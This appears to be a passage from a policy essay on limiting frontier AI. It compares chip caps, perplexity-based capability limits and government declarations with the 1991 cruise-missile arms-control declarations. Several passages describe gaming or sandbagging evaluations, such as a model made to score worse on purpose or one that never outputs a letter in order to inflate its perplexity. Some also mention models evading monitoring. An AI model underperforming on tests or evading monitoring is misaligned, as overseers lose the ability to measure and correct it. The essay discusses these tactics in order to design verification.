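Suppose an agreement holds countries A and B to the same fixed number of chips. Each year, A's methods become three times as efficient and B's become twice as efficient. These rates are illustrative, and published estimates of the real rate vary far more widely.

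| Years under the cap | Effective compute of A | Effective compute of B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 times |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 times |

After three years, B would need 3.4 times as many chips as A to catch up, which the agreement would forbid. By comparison, a side with 880 SLCMs would have had a lead of only 15% at START levels if the other side had none.

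Changing the size of the cap would not reduce A's advantage over B. A fixed number of SLCMs mattered less when there were more counted warheads, but the ratio between A and B is the same whether each has ten thousand chips or ten million.

A defender of a chips-only agreement could object that methods spread. If B learned each of A's methods after a delay of *L* years and had none of its own that A lacked, A's advantage would settle at 3ᴸ instead of growing. The ten best models in late 2025 were within about four months of one another, and a delay that short would leave A about 1.5 times ahead:

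3^0.36 ≈ 1.5

This is a good reason to think the drift would be limited, at least while researchers publish their work and change jobs freely. But a cap on chips would make a secret method more valuable, since it would be one of the few legal ways to get ahead. Companies and governments might then guard their methods more closely. A delay of a year would leave A three times ahead.

A gap in effective compute also exaggerates the gap in ability. In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, multiplied by 0.168. A's advantage after three years would then be worth

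0.168 × ln(27 / 8) ≈ 0.20

points on their scale, about the same as the spread among the ten best models in late 2025. A's own 27-fold gain would be worth about 0.55 points, or roughly one year of progress at the recent pace of the leading models. Ho and colleagues compare a year's progress to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This is only a rough guide, because the figure of 0.168 is uncertain, but it suggests that the cap would slow progress considerably and that the two countries would drift apart gradually.

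Whether gradual drift is acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose. START was meant to keep two rivals in balance, and equal numbers of SLCMs on both sides would have canceled out. Many AI proposals aim to keep every country below a dangerous level of capability. For that purpose, A's 27-fold gain and B's eightfold gain matter more than the gap between them. Even if A and B improved at the same rate, they could cross the dangerous level together without either adding chips.

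### A limit on what models can do

A limit on capability would automatically cover algorithmic progress, because a model's performance depends on both the chips and the methods behind it. OpenAI proposed such a limit in November 2026, and Anthropic, one of its main competitors, replied within two weeks.

The proposal used a measure called perplexity. A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Researchers take a test text of *N* tokens and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is the model's loss:

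*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published some of OpenAI's internal measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. At a loss of about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring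 AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

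Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure. If a developer finds a better pre-training method and uses it on the same chips, perplexity falls, while the count of chips or operations does not change. An employee of METR, an organization that tests AI models, made this point in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

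Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but pointed out that loss measures only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The table shows some of his figures, as given by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page. The last column is Anthropic's own index of capability.

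| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.90 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of its progress came from later stages of training. The scores have improved rapidly since GPT-5.3, so the measure would be more useful now than it would have been then.

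A limit on perplexity would therefore create an uncounted class of its own. Kaplan expects developers to respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap would leave untouched. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, he compared 19 reasoning models whose developers had released them for anyone to download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall:

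6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer exactly. A company under a cap would probably put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover, as Kaplan fears, which would make the slowdown smaller.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so the second looks much more advanced. Davidmanheim thinks such differences would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov corrected for this in his study, and regulators could do the same with a shared test text.

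Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Companies usually want high scores, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse than they are. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some tokens in the test.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, which according to oaoage are a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is the better approach for an agreement, because tests of a finished model include the gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could still make a model do badly on purpose, so somebody outside the company would have to watch how the company trained and tested it.

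### What a declaration could state

If governments could not agree on a treaty limit for AI, they might make parallel declarations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about SLCMs in 1991. They could declare what their algorithms achieve, since declaring how many they have would not be useful.

| Possible declaration | Nearest counterpart in 1991 | What might expose a breach |
|---|---|---|
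| We will train no model that scores above an agreed level this year | The ceiling of 880 | A public release, or tests by outsiders |
| We needed this much compute to reach an agreed score | The annual figures for deployments | A declared model that did the same with less |
| We will not let AI systems conduct AI research without human oversight | The ban on SLCMs with several warheads | Evaluators or whistleblowers inside the company |

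A declared compute figure would show how efficient a country's methods were without revealing the methods. Suppose a government says that it needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the agreed score one year and 4 × 10²⁵ the next. Its rival would learn that the government's methods had become 2.5 times as efficient. Inspectors could confirm that the declared method reaches the score with that much compute, but they could not confirm that the government had no better method. For much the same reason, it was harder to prove that a warhead was absent than that one was present.

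The ceiling on scores would be easier to enforce, because one model above it would prove a violation. But governments would have to agree to a ceiling that restrained them. The United States accepted a limit of 880 missiles partly because it planned to deploy fewer, and a ceiling above every country's plans for AI would be just as easy to accept and achieve as little.

Outside evaluators would make such declarations more credible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading company give evaluators such as METR the same continuing access as its employees, as banks sometimes do for regulators. The evaluators would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic made this commitment in September 2026 without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with such evaluators. In that respect,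 the commitment resembles Bush's speech of September 1991 more than the conditional declarations of July 1991.

Evaluators may reassure a company's own government more than a foreign one. A Chinese or American evaluator with an employee's access to a laboratory in the other country could learn its best methods. Soviet inspectors on American submarines would have posed a similar risk. Sealed tests of finished models are probably a more realistic way to check declarations between rival countries.

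A declaration by companies is also weaker than one by governments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes it as "morally binding", with legislation possible later. The SLCM declarations were at least politically binding, so a breach would have given another government grounds to respond.

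Critics doubt that companies should make these promises at all. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) ends its summary of the accord's terms with "police yourselves". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) answered Amodei's essay by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This objection is strong against a company that grades itself but weaker against rules that governments write and enforce. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went on to call for legislation requiring embedded evaluators, audits and speed limits to keep AI systems from improving themselves without control.

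The American and Chinese governments have taken some first steps. Amodei mentions a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries use their AI dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

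In their 1991 declarations, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep looking for a way to verify SLCM limits but set no deadline. To avoid that failure, the two sides to a declaration on AI could prepare verification in advance. The declaration could expire after a year or two unless they had agreed by then on a shared test and who would run it.
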